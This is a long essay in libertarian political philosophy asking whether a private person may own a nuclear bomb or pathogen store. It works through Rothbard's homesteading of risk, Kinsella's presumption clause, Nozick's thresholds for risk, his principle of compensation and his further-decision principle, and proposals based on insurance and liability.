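Rothbard illustrated how someone could acquire such a right with an airport surrounded by empty land. A developer later builds houses nearby, and the residents sue over the noise. They lose, because the airport has homesteaded the right to make as much noise as it did before the houses were built. If the houses had been there first, the airport would have had to buy the right from their owners. The Mises Wire article applies the same rule to the risk from a bomb. A bomb builder must either live so far from other people that an accident would not affect them, or pay everyone it could affect. A pistol owner needs to do neither, because he can store his gun safely even with people living next door.

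Requiring owners to pay everyone at risk would prevent nearly all private bombs in cities. Suppose 100,000 people live within range, and each has an independent 99.99 per cent chance of accepting some payment. The chance that all of them accept is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who realised that a single refusal would block the bomb could also hold out for a fortune. The rule works almost like a ban, but it leaves the decision to the neighbours and requires no government.

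Fegley and Dominiak wrote in 2021 that merely possessing a weapon violates no property right unless the owners concerned have agreed otherwise. Without such an agreement, the Mises Wire rule forbids Bobby's bomb but theirs permits it, so the neighbours would have to pay him to disarm. Each neighbour would be tempted to let the others pay, and once they had paid, somebody else could start building a bomb in the hope of a similar offer.

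They expect this situation to be rare, because people in a free society could join communities whose members agree on rules about weapons. Gun enthusiasts could live in one and Karen in another. Block objects that a community could place its atom bomb one foot from the border of the next one, where the neighbors would be in as much danger as the members without having agreed to the rules. Fegley and Dominiak respond that the rules established by the original homesteader are what matter. This answers Block only where the bomb owner settled before the neighbors did.

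Their examples are therefore about people who arrive first. A space pioneer puts a nuclear bomb on his mantelpiece on an empty planet, and settlers who later move within range have no right to make him disarm. If he founded a city around the bomb and people moved there knowing about it, he could keep it however crowded the city became. This is a strong argument against the Blocks' curve, on which a dense population alone rules out powerful weapons. Block has accepted elsewhere that consent matters, since he defends "murder parks" in which people agree to shoot at one another behind thick walls. The walls protect people outside who have not agreed, but no wall would protect them from a nuclear bomb.

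Fegley and Dominiak also accuse Block of contradicting his own defence of blackmail, which holds that two legal acts can never add up to an illegal one. Living on Earth is legal, and he thinks owning a nuclear bomb is legal on Jupiter, so by his rule doing both should be legal too. This shows that Block is inconsistent, but it doesn't undermine the ban, because his rule is false. Swinging a bat is legal and so is standing next to a stranger, but it can be illegal to swing a bat while standing next to a stranger.

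Fegley and Dominiak's homesteading argument fits awkwardly with their claim that possession violates nobody's rights. If that claim is true, the pioneer needs no special right to keep his bomb, and it doesn't matter who came first. They present the planned city as a case that holds even if Block is right that possession is a threat, so they can treat homesteading as a fallback. But it would not help Bobby, whose neighbours were already there, so he has to rely on the claim that possession violates nobody's rights.

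It is also doubtful that anyone can homestead a risk in the way that an airport homesteads noise. The airport sends sound across the empty land, where a buyer can hear it, but an unexploded bomb sends nothing, so it is harder to say what its owner has been using. Under Kinsella's principles, a first user must establish a link to the resource that other people can ascertain. A pioneer who kept his bomb secret would fail this condition. One who advertised it might acquire a right to impose a particular level of risk, but not a right to set the bomb off, or to increase the risk by replacing his atomic bomb with a hydrogen bomb, just as the airport could not double its noise. Children born in the city would also never have agreed to the risk.

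### A presumption against the owner

Each default is hard to accept as a rule for every risk. Requiring people to buy the consent of everyone they endanger would forbid driving a car or installing a gas boiler. But if endangering people never violates their rights, a man who digs a pit may leave it there until someone falls in.

Kinsella's document takes a position between these two. It defines a device of mass destruction as one that, in normal operation, cannot distinguish aggressors from bystanders and whose damage is foreseeably "mass-lethal". It presumes that possessing one is a standing threat if this foreseeably endangers innocent people. The owner can rebut the presumption by proving to everyone affected, or to a neutral arbiter, that robust safeguards eliminate any substantial risk of wrongful harm. If he fails, others may take proportionate action to neutralise the danger, after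 giving notice and going to arbitration if there is time. Kinsella (2025), in *The Universal Principles of Liberty, with Mark Maresca of The White Pillbox*, explains that he was reluctant to include such a specific clause. He says the clause treats these devices as aggressive because of their likely effect on innocent people, but does not ban them as such.

The clause avoids several difficulties in the older debate. It doesn't depend on whether possession is an act or whether the neighbours are frightened, and it covers a secret bomb as soon as someone finds out. The arbiter can also overrule a single neighbour who holds out for a very large payment. A laboratory could keep a sample of plague to develop a cure, as a prize-winning student essay published by the Mises Institute (2026) points out. In the essay's summary, ownership alone is not aggression, but possession that foreseeably endangers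 others is a presumptive threat.

The clause's drawback is that it reverses Rothbard's burden of proof. He wanted courts to "lean over backwards" to avoid coercing an innocent man, but the clause requires the owner to prove that he is safe. A defender could say that Rothbard's rule suits cases where a court can wait for evidence and compensate the victims later, and that neither is possible after a nuclear explosion. That is a reasonable argument for treating nuclear weapons differently, but it rests on the size and permanence of the harm, not on anything the owner has done.

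Bobby would almost certainly lose under this clause, because keeping the weapon on a mantelpiece is not a robust safeguard. An owner with a vault and armed guards would be harder to judge, because the document sets no threshold for substantial risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone in a city of a million people amounts to an average of one death a year.

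## How much risk may one person impose on others?

Kinsella's clause requires an arbiter to look for substantial risk but doesn't give a figure. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. He concluded that no theory of natural rights (rights people have even without a government) yet included a precise threshold.

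### Ban the act, pay the victims or pay everyone exposed

Suppose a man wants to blast rock on his own land, and each explosion has a small chance of injuring a neighbour. Nozick describes three ways to treat such an act. The neighbours may ban it and punish him for doing it, even if nobody gets hurt and he offers to pay for any damage. They may allow it as long as he compensates the people he injures. Or they may allow it as long as he compensates everyone he endangers, including those who are never hurt.

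Paying only the injured is much cheaper to administer, because most risky acts hurt nobody. But it fails when the injury is death, since a dead person cannot collect. As a partial remedy, Nozick suggests that the law could make a killer pay the victim's estate, and that people could sell the right to that payment while they are alive to enjoy the money, to a company that buys many such rights. If the payment were $10 million and the chance of death one in a million, the right would be worth at most $10. This still would not make up for a death, and it works only if killers can pay. If Bobby's bomb killed 100,000 people, he would owe $1 trillion, which he could not pay, so nobody would buy a claim against him.

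Nozick thinks it would be fairer to pay everyone exposed to a risk, but somebody would have to work out what each driver owed each pedestrian. This would be enormously cumbersome even with central records and a single settlement every few months. The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a simpler exchange, in which people agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Instead of being paid, each person gets the freedom to drive in return for accepting the danger from other people's cars. Nozick objects that this is unfair to children who die on the road before they are old enough to impose such risks themselves.

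Bobby's bomb does not obviously fit Fried's risk pool, because his neighbours would be accepting a risk that none of them imposes on him. If every household had a bomb, the risks would be equal, but hardly anyone would join, because the pool covers only risks that people would willingly run to pursue their own goals.

If full compensation leaves victims no worse off, a ban needs some other justification. Nozick's main one is that a ban prevents uncompensated fear. A man who learns that someone will break his arm still dreads it, even if he will be paid $500 more than full compensation. If the law allowed assault as long as the attacker compensated the victim, everyone would worry about being attacked, but only the victims would receive anything.

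Fear is a poor guide to small risks. Nozick notes that an injury people would dread if it were certain may not worry them when it is unlikely. He also wonders whether people who grew up among random dangers would get used to them, and asks in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers. Fear also cannot be the only ground for a ban. Nozick thinks others may stop a man who consults tea leaves to decide whom to punish, even if he does so only once every ten years and causes no general alarm. A secret bomb would cause no alarm either, so a ban on it would need some other ground.

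### The price of a stolen penny

Nozick considered a rule that would settle the matter by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that an act harms a particular person, H the size of the harm, and v a fixed limit that is the same for all acts. The act violates that person's rights if

p × H ≥ v

The worse the harm, the lower the probability that anyone may impose. The difficulty lies in choosing v.

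Natural-rights theorists traditionally hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A theft is certain to cause its harm, so the probability p is 1, the harm H is one cent, and the threshold v for forbidden expected harm can be no higher than one cent. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure American government agencies use, the rule forbids any risk of death of 0.01 / 10,000,000, or one in a billion, or more. Over a year, almost any motorist imposes a bigger risk than that on the people who live along his route, so the rule would forbid driving.

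Raising v causes the opposite problem. Suppose a year of driving imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on a neighbour. If a death counts as a $10 million harm, the expected harm is $10, so v must be above $10 to permit driving. But then, under the rule, a thief who takes $9 from the neighbour's wallet violates nobody's rights. Nozick rejected the rule because the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to choose a limit between these results.

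A defender of the rule could set one limit for harms that are certain and a higher one for risks. But a thief could then claim the higher limit by building a machine that has a 99 per cent chance of taking $9 from a stranger. It seems to matter that the thief is trying to take the money while the driver is trying not to hit anyone, and the formula does not account for intent.

The result also depends on what counts as one act. If v is $5, a year of driving violates the neighbour's rights. But the expected harm from a single day's driving is less than three cents, so the driver could describe his year as 365 permissible acts. Bobby could likewise ask his neighbours to judge each day of keeping his bomb as a separate act.

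Nozick suggested in a footnote that it might be a mistake to look for a probability threshold, since any threshold other than zero or one was almost bound to look arbitrary. He thought a better theory might start from something other than probability, and might forbid one act while permitting another with a greater expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

### Small risks to very many people

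The formula tests an act by its expected harm to each person separately. This suits a theory in which one person's gains can't offset another's losses, but it makes the number of people at risk irrelevant. An act that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of the world's 8 billion people has an expected harm of $10 per person, the same as in the driving example. Any limit that permits the driving therefore permits this act too, even though it would kill 8,000 people on average.

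Very different risks can produce that average. If the risks are independent, as when a pollutant gives a few people a fatal disease, about 8,000 people will die, and there is practically no chance that everyone survives. If the risks all depend on one event, such as the escape of a pathogen that would kill everybody, there is a one in a million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does.

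A believer in rights can forbid the pollutant without adding up deaths, because it is almost certain to kill someone, even if nobody knows whom. But a rule against acts that will almost certainly kill someone would permit the pathogen, which has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing anyone. A rule that forbids both must depend on how many people would die. Bobby's bomb is like the pathogen on a smaller scale, since it will either kill nobody or destroy much of a city.

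A theorist could use the number of potential victims to decide whether an act is too dangerous without accepting a full cost-benefit analysis, in which the owner's enjoyment could outweigh their deaths. Nozick's remarks on pollution suggest another way of counting. If a polluter does twenty cents' worth of damage to every person in the United States, nobody will find it worthwhile to sue, although the total is tens of millions of dollars. Nozick proposes that lawyers could sue on behalf of everyone at once and pass on the money, which works for pollution because the victims are still alive to collect it. The total matters because each person has their own claim, and nobody has to sacrifice one person to benefit another.

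Small risks also add up when many people impose them. Suppose 10,000 people in a city each keep a bomb that has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding in any year. The chance that at least one explodes is about one per cent a year. Nozick discussed the same problem in the case of private enforcers of justice. He thought people could be entitled to stop a collection of acts that is dangerous as a whole, but that banning every act would be needlessly strict if a few could safely continue.

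Nozick could not say who should choose the few people allowed to continue a risky activity. A protection firm has only the rights that its clients transfer to it, and no client has a right to decide which of his neighbours may continue. The people concerned could hold a lottery for a limited number of permits, but each would do better to stay out of the agreement and carry on while the others stopped. Nozick remarks that a society might allow mining and railways because they are valuable, while forbidding a form of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to passers-by. Without a state, nobody has the authority to make that judgement for everyone. A total ban on private bombs avoids choosing among the owners, but its supporters still have to explain why the most careful owner must give up his bomb because of the other 9,999 owners.

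### What do people owe those they restrict?

Nozick did not find a general limit on risk, but he proposed a rule for compensating people whom a ban disadvantages. A man with epilepsy who wants to drive might never hit anyone, but nobody can know that in advance. Banning him from driving makes other people safer, but it leaves him badly off in a society where nearly everyone drives. The principle of compensation requires the people who gain safety to make up for this disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis.

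People who forbid a risky act do not have to compensate everyone they restrict. A woman owes nothing to a man whom she stops from playing Russian roulette on her. People who live near a factory need not replace the profits it loses when they forbid a cheap but dangerous manufacturing process. Nozick first explained why someone forbidden to drive is owed compensation, but the roulette player and the factory are not, by saying that driving is a normal part of almost everyone's life. But he saw that almost any act can be described as a normal one. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, the factory's process is a dangerous way of earning a living, and Bobby could describe what he does as decorating his mantelpiece.

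Nozick therefore based compensation on how a ban affects the person, rather than on the type of act banned. Those who impose the ban must compensate him only for any disadvantage it causes him relative to the normal situation. The manufacturer gets nothing because he has other profitable ways of working. If the dangerous process were his only possible livelihood, he might be entitled to something. Nozick allows that the same might hold for a man whose only possible enjoyment is playing Russian roulette on others with a gun that has 100,000 chambers. Bobby would get nothing for his trophy, because he can display something else. A vaccine researcher whose only trade requires dangerous microbes would have a better claim.

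This rule helps address the risk that paying bomb owners to disarm could lead other people to build bombs in the hope of a similar offer. Nozick distinguishes buying someone's restraint from ordinary trade. Someone who pays a neighbour merely to stop endangering him is like a shopkeeper who pays a protection racket. He ends up no better off than if the neighbour did not exist, whereas a baker's customer does benefit from the baker's existence. Nozick therefore lets the neighbour claim only for the disadvantage of stopping, not for whatever a frightened person would pay. Anyone who builds a bomb just to sell his restraint would receive nothing.

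Nozick argues that a right to forbid an act can be conditional on compensating the person restricted. This leaves a middle position between an unconditional right to forbid the bomb and no right to forbid it. The condition discourages needless bans, because people will not pay for extra safety that is worth less to them than what the restricted person loses. But it has no such effect where people owe no compensation. Neighbours could forbid an unusual hobby, such as amateur rocketry, without paying, however small the danger, unless some other rule determined which risks are "serious enough to justify prohibition". Nozick had no such rule, and he admitted that the principle of compensation itself was still "somewhat fuzzy".

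### The anarchists' objections

Nozick used the principle to argue that the strongest protection firm in an area could become a state without violating anyone's rights. The firm would stop outsiders from using unreliable methods of justice against its clients, and compensate them by protecting them too. Anarchists soon attacked the argument.

Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, objected that once people may use force against an activity because it is risky, "the sky is then the limit". For example, a government could impose Prohibition because alcohol is too risky, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Rothbard would allow force only against someone "directly engaged in an overt act of aggression". He added that nobody can measure risk except in rare cases such as roulette, where the same random event happens many times. Following Williamson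 Evers, another libertarian, he held that each person should bear the risks to his own body and property. He may reduce them by buying insurance, for example, but not by coercing others.

His claim about measurement goes too far. Life insurers estimate the risk of death successfully, although no two customers are alike. The claim has more force in Bobby's case, because nobody has records of how often homemade atomic bombs go off. But unknown odds don't imply that the neighbours should bear the risk.

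Rothbard's rule also has awkward results when something is dangerous but nobody is attacking anyone. Mack, defending Nozick against Rothbard, imagines a huge dead tree with a 10 per cent chance of falling on the house next door if a storm comes. Under Rothbard's rule, the neighbours would apparently have to wait for it to fall. Mack thinks they may require the owner to remove it if they pay some or all of the cost. He finds three bands of risk in Nozick's theory: small risks that people must tolerate, moderate risks that they may forbid if they pay compensation, and large risks that they may forbid without paying.

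This is a good answer to the charge that Nozick's principle permits unlimited coercion, since coercion in the middle band costs money. But Mack does not say where the bands begin and end. A bomb with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a city of a million people is far less likely to do so than the tree is to fall, but its average toll is probably higher. So Bobby's bomb could belong in the lowest band or the highest, depending on whether probability or average toll determines the band.

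In *Whither anarchy?* (1977), the legal theorist Randy Barnett objected that people's rights depend on the facts, not on how reliably a procedure establishes those facts or how sure anyone is of them. In his view, the owner of a stolen television may take it back from the thief even if he is not certain who stole it, and an innocent person may resist even the most careful court. Barnett agreed that people should try to be careful, but he regarded this as a moral aim, not a limit on their rights.

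Barnett was writing about courts and punishment, but his argument, applied to Bobby, seems to make the neighbours' right to disarm the bomb depend on whether it will go off. They may disarm it even on a guess if it will, but they wrong him by touching it if it won't. That might be a sensible way to judge them afterwards, but it does not help them decide what to do.

Barnett's other objection is that "compensation does not make an aggression permissible or justified" (quoted in Warren 2026, *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*). Warren also reports Mack's reply that this begs the question, because Nozick denies that forbidding a dangerous act and compensating the person who is forbidden from doing it violates rights.

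Barnett did notice a real change in the book, however. For Nozick, a right usually gives its holder a veto, but in chapter 4 it often gives only a claim to compensation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The holder keeps the veto where compensation is impossible, as with killing. So Bobby's neighbours certainly have a veto over their own deaths, but this does not settle whether they have one over a small chance of death.

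Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma about procedures. Roughly, if people have a right that others use only reliable methods on them, they may stop unreliable ones without paying, so compensation is superfluous. If compensation is needed to make the restriction legitimate, it replaces consent, which conflicts with Nozick's commitment to voluntary agreement. Nozick intends his conditional right to forbid to avoid this dilemma, but he does not derive that right from any deeper principle.

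Still, requiring consent for everything would be worse. The left-wing anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, whom Warren also quotes, wrote that people would then be unable to "lift a finger for fear of encroaching on one another's moral space".

### Aggressive actions in place of risky ones

Warren sides with Rothbard but tries to explain more exactly which dangers people may resist. A robber who forces his way into a house and points a gun at the owner has not yet shot anyone, and the gun may be empty or a toy. A defender of Nozick could say that a householder who shoots first is acting on a probability, as neighbours do when they ban a dangerous factory, and that Nozick and Rothbard differ only about how much risk is too much. Warren considers this probably Nozick's best reply, but he rejects it. He thinks the robber differs in kind from a group of known robbers who meet for pizza, because a reasonable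 person would judge that the robber has begun an attack, while the meeting only makes a robbery more likely. Warren would let people defend themselves against aggressive action in the everyday sense, and he thinks nobody should define it by a threshold of probability.

This idea handles the cases that the formula got wrong. Someone who steals a penny acts aggressively and a careful driver does not, whatever the expected harm. But the idea works less well for people who are dangerous without being hostile. Warren admits in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. This gap is serious here because Bobby is much more like a reckless experimenter than a robber.

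Warren also imagines Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren thinks people may kill a mad scientist to save the world, and that the idea of aggressive action largely covers such cases. But much depends on the professor's character. Suppose Professor Careless builds the same machine out of curiosity, never means to use it, and leaves the button where the cat can step on it. The danger may be greater, but it is hard to find an aggressive action.

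Other philosophers instead accept a right against exposure to risk itself, a view that Warren says became more common after Nozick. He names Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), David McCarthy (1997) and Fei Song (2019) as examples. Drunk drivers, Professor Careless and Bobby could all infringe such a right, but so would careful drivers unless it applied only above some level of risk. Its supporters therefore need either a threshold or an account of when people may override the right. Warren objects especially to McCarthy's approach because it brings harms, benefits and their probabilities into the theory of rights. He finds similar thinking in Dennis McKerlie (1986), who argued that natural-rights theories cannot successfully make exceptions for risky actions.

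### If the alternative is catastrophe

A theorist who cannot show that Bobby violates anyone's rights might still say that Bobby's rights must give way because so many lives are at stake. Warren observes that Nozick left open whether rights can give way for this reason, and that natural-rights theorists disagree about it. He describes a position on which rights are absolute except when nobody can ask for consent (a doctor treating an unconscious stranger), when a moral catastrophe is imminent, or when a minor violation prevents a major one (someone running across a stranger's land to escape an axe murderer). Warren himself doubts some of these exceptions.

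Someone can accept an exception for catastrophe without accepting every measure that might prevent one. Barnett holds that nobody may torture an innocent person to get information that would stop a bomb, even if this would protect more people's rights than it violated. Warren likewise would not torture an innocent child to save the world from Martian blackmailers. Taking Bobby's bomb is a far smaller intrusion, and he created the danger himself, so someone could consistently confiscate it while refusing to torture anyone.

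Applying the exception still requires judging probabilities. In Warren's wording the catastrophe must be imminent, but neighbours who wait for that will probably be too late, just as they would be in self-defence. Yet if any chance of catastrophe is enough, the exception could justify seizing almost anything. A defender might answer that the required probability should depend on what the owner stands to lose. Bobby would lose only a trophy, so even a small chance of destroying a city might justify taking it, while locking him up for years would need much stronger grounds. This is more plausible than a single threshold for all acts, but it involves weighing the owner's loss against other people's safety.

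It also requires an estimate of how dangerous the bomb is. An engineer might be able to estimate the chance of an accident, but the chance of a deliberate explosion depends on what Bobby decides. Nozick treats dangers that depend on someone's decisions separately, in chapter 6.

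## May the state act before the owner has decided to do harm?

Nozick's theory of risk seemed to permit too much. If a protection firm may forbid risky acts, the largest firm in an area could apparently forbid people to join its rivals, because a stronger rival might one day attack. In chapter 6, Nozick looked for a reason why the firm may not do this, starting with the ordinary view of preventive war.

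### An arms build-up and a countdown

On that view, a country may attack a neighbour that is about to attack it, or that has announced it will attack once its forces are ready. It may not attack a neighbour merely for growing stronger, even though strong countries often start wars. Nozick argues that this difference does not depend on how likely an attack is, because it would remain even if an attack were equally likely in both cases.

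Suppose country Y is building up its army, and neutral experts put the chance that it will attack country X within ten years at 20 per cent. Now suppose Y instead has a new device with a 20 per cent chance of conquering X, which will otherwise do nothing. Y has committed itself to using the device within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick thinks X may attack now, or may first give Y two days to dismantle the device. X could also defend itself if Y were spinning a roulette wheel that had a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of war on X. But X may not attack Y for arming, even when the danger is just as great.

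Nozick distinguishes the countdown from the army by whether someone must still make a significant new decision to do wrong. Once the countdown is running, nobody must, though soldiers may have to obey orders and Y's leaders may have to reaffirm their decision. The army will harm X only if Y's leaders later decide to use it.

The two cases also differ in timing, which might explain part, but not all, of the difference in verdicts. A country with ten years to prepare can look for allies or negotiate, while a country with one week may have to attack. But if the device had a ten-year countdown that only force could stop, X would surely still be allowed to destroy it. X's rights are less clear if Y's leaders will vote on war next Friday and have a 20 per cent chance of voting for it. Nozick would say that X must wait for the vote.

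### Three versions of the rule

Nozick tentatively proposed a rule for acts that would be harmless if the agent were unalterably set against any later decision to do wrong. Others may forbid such an act only if the agent has already planned it as a step towards the wrong. This rule can be called the "further-decision principle". Nozick gave a weaker form of it and two stronger ones, which protect the agent more.

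Suppose Bobby finishes his bomb on Monday, as a trophy. On Wednesday, after a quarrel with the city council, he decides to destroy the city. On Friday morning he starts a timer, which he can cancel until noon.

The weakest form lets others forbid wrong decisions, acts that carry them out, and dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision. Under this form, the neighbours may stop Bobby from Wednesday onwards, even if he is only buying a battery for the timer. A stronger form lets them forbid only the last wrong decision needed to produce the harm, which he makes on Friday morning. The strongest form lets them forbid only going past the last clear point at which he could reverse that decision, so they have to wait until noon. Under all three forms, they may not stop him on Monday or Tuesday. Nozick did not choose between the forms, because even the weakest was enough to stop a firm from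 banning its rivals.

Nozick saw that people who wait may be too weak to defend themselves when the wrong comes. He replied that it is "not absurd" to require them to hold back if the other side's early steps involve no commitment to wrongdoing and it has good reasons for taking them. This modest defence works better for protection firms than for bombs. A firm that has waited too long can still fight from a weaker position, but Bobby's neighbours will be dead if they wait too long. Nozick also declined to provide the theory behind his distinction, so he gave no deeper reason for accepting it when waiting means losing a city.

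Some writers on criminal law draw a similar line. The legal scholar Dennis Baker classes the harm from widespread gun ownership as remote, because it depends on the owner or someone else independently choosing to misuse a gun. Baker does not conclude that the law must ignore remote harms, but he requires that the forbidden conduct actually cause harm or pose a real risk of it. This condition is less demanding than Nozick's, and keeping a live atomic bomb in a garage could plausibly meet it.

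### Publishing the plans of bank alarms

Nozick's first version of the principle also protects acts that merely help other people do wrong. His example is publishing the plans of bank alarm systems. The plans would do no harm unless someone decided to rob a bank, so the principle protects the publisher, who might be an engineer exposing a flaw.

Nozick was less sure about acts whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers. He called these the clearest candidates for prohibition, but asked whether one can always imagine an "eccentric with legitimate though odd reasons". He then set these acts aside and focused on acts such as strengthening a protection firm, which people can do for respectable reasons like self-defence and which lead to harm only if the agent himself later decides to do wrong.

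The principle does not excuse everyone who works through other people. Nozick rejects the idea that responsibility for a crime is a fixed amount, with none left for the instigator if the person who committed it is fully responsible. If two people murder a third, each may receive the full punishment. So a man who hands a terrorist a bomb and urges him to use it cannot excuse himself by saying that the terrorist made the final decision. It is harder to judge someone who publishes dangerous information and hopes nobody will misuse it, as a developer who releases a model's weights may do.

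Baker's *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* (2007) discusses people with an even weaker connection to the eventual crime. Some cities have cracked down on begging because, according to the "broken windows" theory, beggars signal to criminals that nobody is policing a neighbourhood. Baker objects that this unfairly punishes beggars for inadvertent consequences of what they do. The publisher of the alarm plans has a weaker complaint, since anyone can foresee that burglars will want to read them.

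### Preventive restraint

Nozick uses "preventive restraint" for any restriction on people meant to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights. The most extreme form is imprisoning someone because he seems unusually likely to commit a crime. Milder forms include making him report to an official every week, keeping him out of certain places at certain hours, and gun control. Gun control counts because it restricts people who have shot nobody, in case they do so later. Nozick excludes laws against publishing plans for alarm systems, apparently because they guard against other people's crimes rather than the publisher's. A ban on Bobby's bomb would mostly resemble gun control.

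Nozick could not reject prevention altogether, because his minimal state forbids people to enforce justice by unreliable methods, even though an avenger who uses them might punish only the guilty. He was not sure that justice distinguishes this prohibition from preventive restraint, but he thought the further-decision principle might. An avenger who relies on flimsy evidence can hurt an innocent person without any further decision to do wrong, whereas a peaceful gun owner would have to decide to shoot someone.

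This reasoning assumes that the person can still choose. Nozick thought preventive restraint might seem legitimate to the extent that people regard someone as a mechanism already set in motion that may do wrong. His remark suggests a reason for the principle, though he did not spell it out. Disarming someone because of what he may decide treats him as a hazard rather than as a person who could decide well.

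Even where restraint is permissible, the principle of compensation requires the people who gain safety to compensate those they restrain, because many of those restrained would never have harmed anyone. Compensation may be easy for minor requirements, but a curfew would call for a large payment, and detention would be almost impossible to compensate. Nozick imagined detaining people in a fenced and guarded resort with hotels and recreational facilities, so pleasant that outsiders tried to get in. He meant this to show what supporters of preventive detention would have to pay for, not as a proposal.

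These two conditions leave "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint. The further-decision principle rules out restraining anyone who has not yet decided to do wrong, and the cost of compensation discourages the public from restraining anyone else.

In his reply to Nozick, reprinted in Mises Daily, Rothbard asked why Nozick's state should not lock up every black teenage boy in America until his statistical risk of crime fell with age, and compensate the boys with playgrounds and good food. He also mentioned a plan to identify future criminals in primary school. Both examples are good warnings about what governments might do with predictions, but Nozick has an answer to them. The children have not decided to commit any crime, so the further-decision principle protects them however generous the compensation.

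Bobby would be owed nothing for his trophy, so the cost of compensation would not protect him. His defence therefore depends almost entirely on the further-decision principle.

### A stable bomb, an unstable bomb and a leaking store

Nozick did not discuss private weapons of mass destruction in this chapter, so what follows is an inference from his principle.

Suppose first that Bobby's bomb is stable and cannot explode unless someone arms it. If his decision not to use it could never change, the bomb would remain harmless. Under all three forms of the principle, the possibility that he might change his mind does not entitle his neighbours to take it. The principle as first stated would also protect Bobby from a ban based on what a thief might do, just as it protects the publisher of the alarm plans. But the weaker form is mainly about the agent's own later decisions, so it might allow a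 rule requiring him to lock the bomb in a vault against thieves.

An unstable bomb is different because, like Y's device, it can cause harm without any further decision by anyone. If decaying explosives might go off in a heatwave, the neighbours may forbid the bomb once the risk is high enough, although Nozick never says how high that is. They might have to let Bobby keep it if he can make it stable. Chapter 6 draws a line very similar to the one Warren accuses Nozick of blurring, between starting to violate someone's rights and merely making a violation more likely, and it puts risks that need no further decision on the forbidden side.

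The contrast between the two bombs also makes Nozick's principle harder to accept. Suppose the unstable bomb has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in any year because of its chemistry, and the stable bomb has the same chance because its owner may lose his temper. Over fifty years, each has about a 5 per cent chance of destroying the city. Under Nozick's principle, the state may ban only the unstable bomb. A neighbour could reasonably ask why she should have to accept the danger from the stable bomb just because it comes from its owner's will rather than his explosives. Respect for Bobby's power to choose is part of an answer, but she has no say in his choice.

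In practice the neighbours may not know which kind of bomb they live next to. Warren quotes a passage where Nozick lets the dominant protection firm forbid methods of enforcing justice when it has too little information about whether they are reliable. If the same holds for weapons, the firm could forbid any homemade bomb until the owner lets an engineer inspect it. Warren objects that this permits coercion against unknown risks as well as known ones. The objection is serious for a theory meant to limit coercion, but it is weaker here because Bobby can easily supply the missing information and his neighbours cannot get it without him. An inspection rule would stop many garage bombs, though a competent builder's bomb could pass inspection.

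A leaking store of pathogens is the easiest case. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, though nobody had decided to release them. A contagious disease would spread further as people went to work or visited their families, but those are not wrong decisions. So the principle gives the owner of a leaking store no protection, even if he is developing a vaccine. If the store is properly sealed, he is in the same position as the owner of a stable bomb, and has a better reason for keeping it.

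### Weapons with no rightful use

The pinpointing test might fill the gap that the stable bomb leaves. Block and Block treat the law on weapons as almost entirely a matter of geography, so they pay little attention to what the owner has decided. Nozick's principle emphasizes the owner's decision over geography. The test and the principle can be combined into an argument for a ban, although neither Nozick nor Block and Block made it.

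By the pinpointing test, nobody can rightly use an atomic bomb in a city. If the only possible purpose of building one there is to do wrong, then anyone who builds one on purpose has already decided to do wrong. Building it is then a planned step towards that wrong, and even Nozick's principle allows others to forbid such a step. This argument has an advantage over placing the bomb in the class that Nozick set aside, acts that help other people do wrong, because he never decided whether anyone may forbid those acts.

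The argument fails if the owner has some other purpose, such as displaying the bomb as a museum piece. But a museum doesn't need a live weapon. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in Albuquerque displays the casings of two of the bombs that fell at Palomares, and visitors lose nothing because the casings can't explode. A state could therefore let Bobby keep only the casing, as the Blocks would let their collector do.

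Bobby could answer that he values authenticity, as some people want an original painting rather than a perfect copy. He is then the eccentric Nozick imagined, and his odd reason defeats the claim that wrongdoing is an owner's only possible purpose. Supporters of a ban could lower the standard and ask what purpose an owner is likely to have. That is more sensible, since hardly anyone builds an atomic bomb for authenticity, and an attacker could easily call himself a collector. But the law would then disarm a few sincere collectors because of what most bomb builders intend, which is the kind of preventive restraint that Nozick's principle rules out.

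An owner who wants the bomb as a deterrent has a respectable aim but a weaker defence against early state action. If he means his threat, he has already decided to kill innocent people in some circumstances. His neighbours need not wait for a further decision, just as they need not if a country announces that it will attack under certain conditions. If he is bluffing, he has still chosen to make the threat, which is itself wrong. Oddly, this gives a man who openly explains why he wants the bomb less protection than a collector who says nothing.

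The deterrent owner might challenge the claim that his bomb has no rightful use. That claim depends on Rothbard's rule against ever harming bystanders, and Nozick did not commit himself to it. He left open whether a defender may harm innocent shields, meaning people in the way of the only available means of stopping a threat, such as captives strapped to the front of an aggressor's tanks. If a defender may sometimes harm them, an atomic bomb might have a rightful use against an invading army that nothing else could stop. But it would still have no rightful use against burglars, because Bobby could stop them with a locked door or a pistol.

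## Could insurance and liability replace a ban?

If Bobby had to pay for the danger he creates, his neighbours might never need to settle whether owning the bomb violates their rights. In *Chaos Theory*, a pair of essays on law and defence without a state, Murphy (2010) leaves the matter to insurers. He admits to feeling "a bit silly" arguing that people should be able to stockpile atomic weapons in their basements, although a strict reading of many libertarian arguments would allow it.

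In Murphy's stateless society, contracts serve most of the functions of criminal law. Anyone who takes a job, rents a flat or enters a shopping mall agrees to pay damages if an arbitrator finds that he has robbed or killed someone. Few people could afford the damages for a killing, so employers and landlords require an insurer to guarantee payment. The premium depends on the client's risk, and Murphy thinks that a client with no criminal record might pay only about $10 a year.

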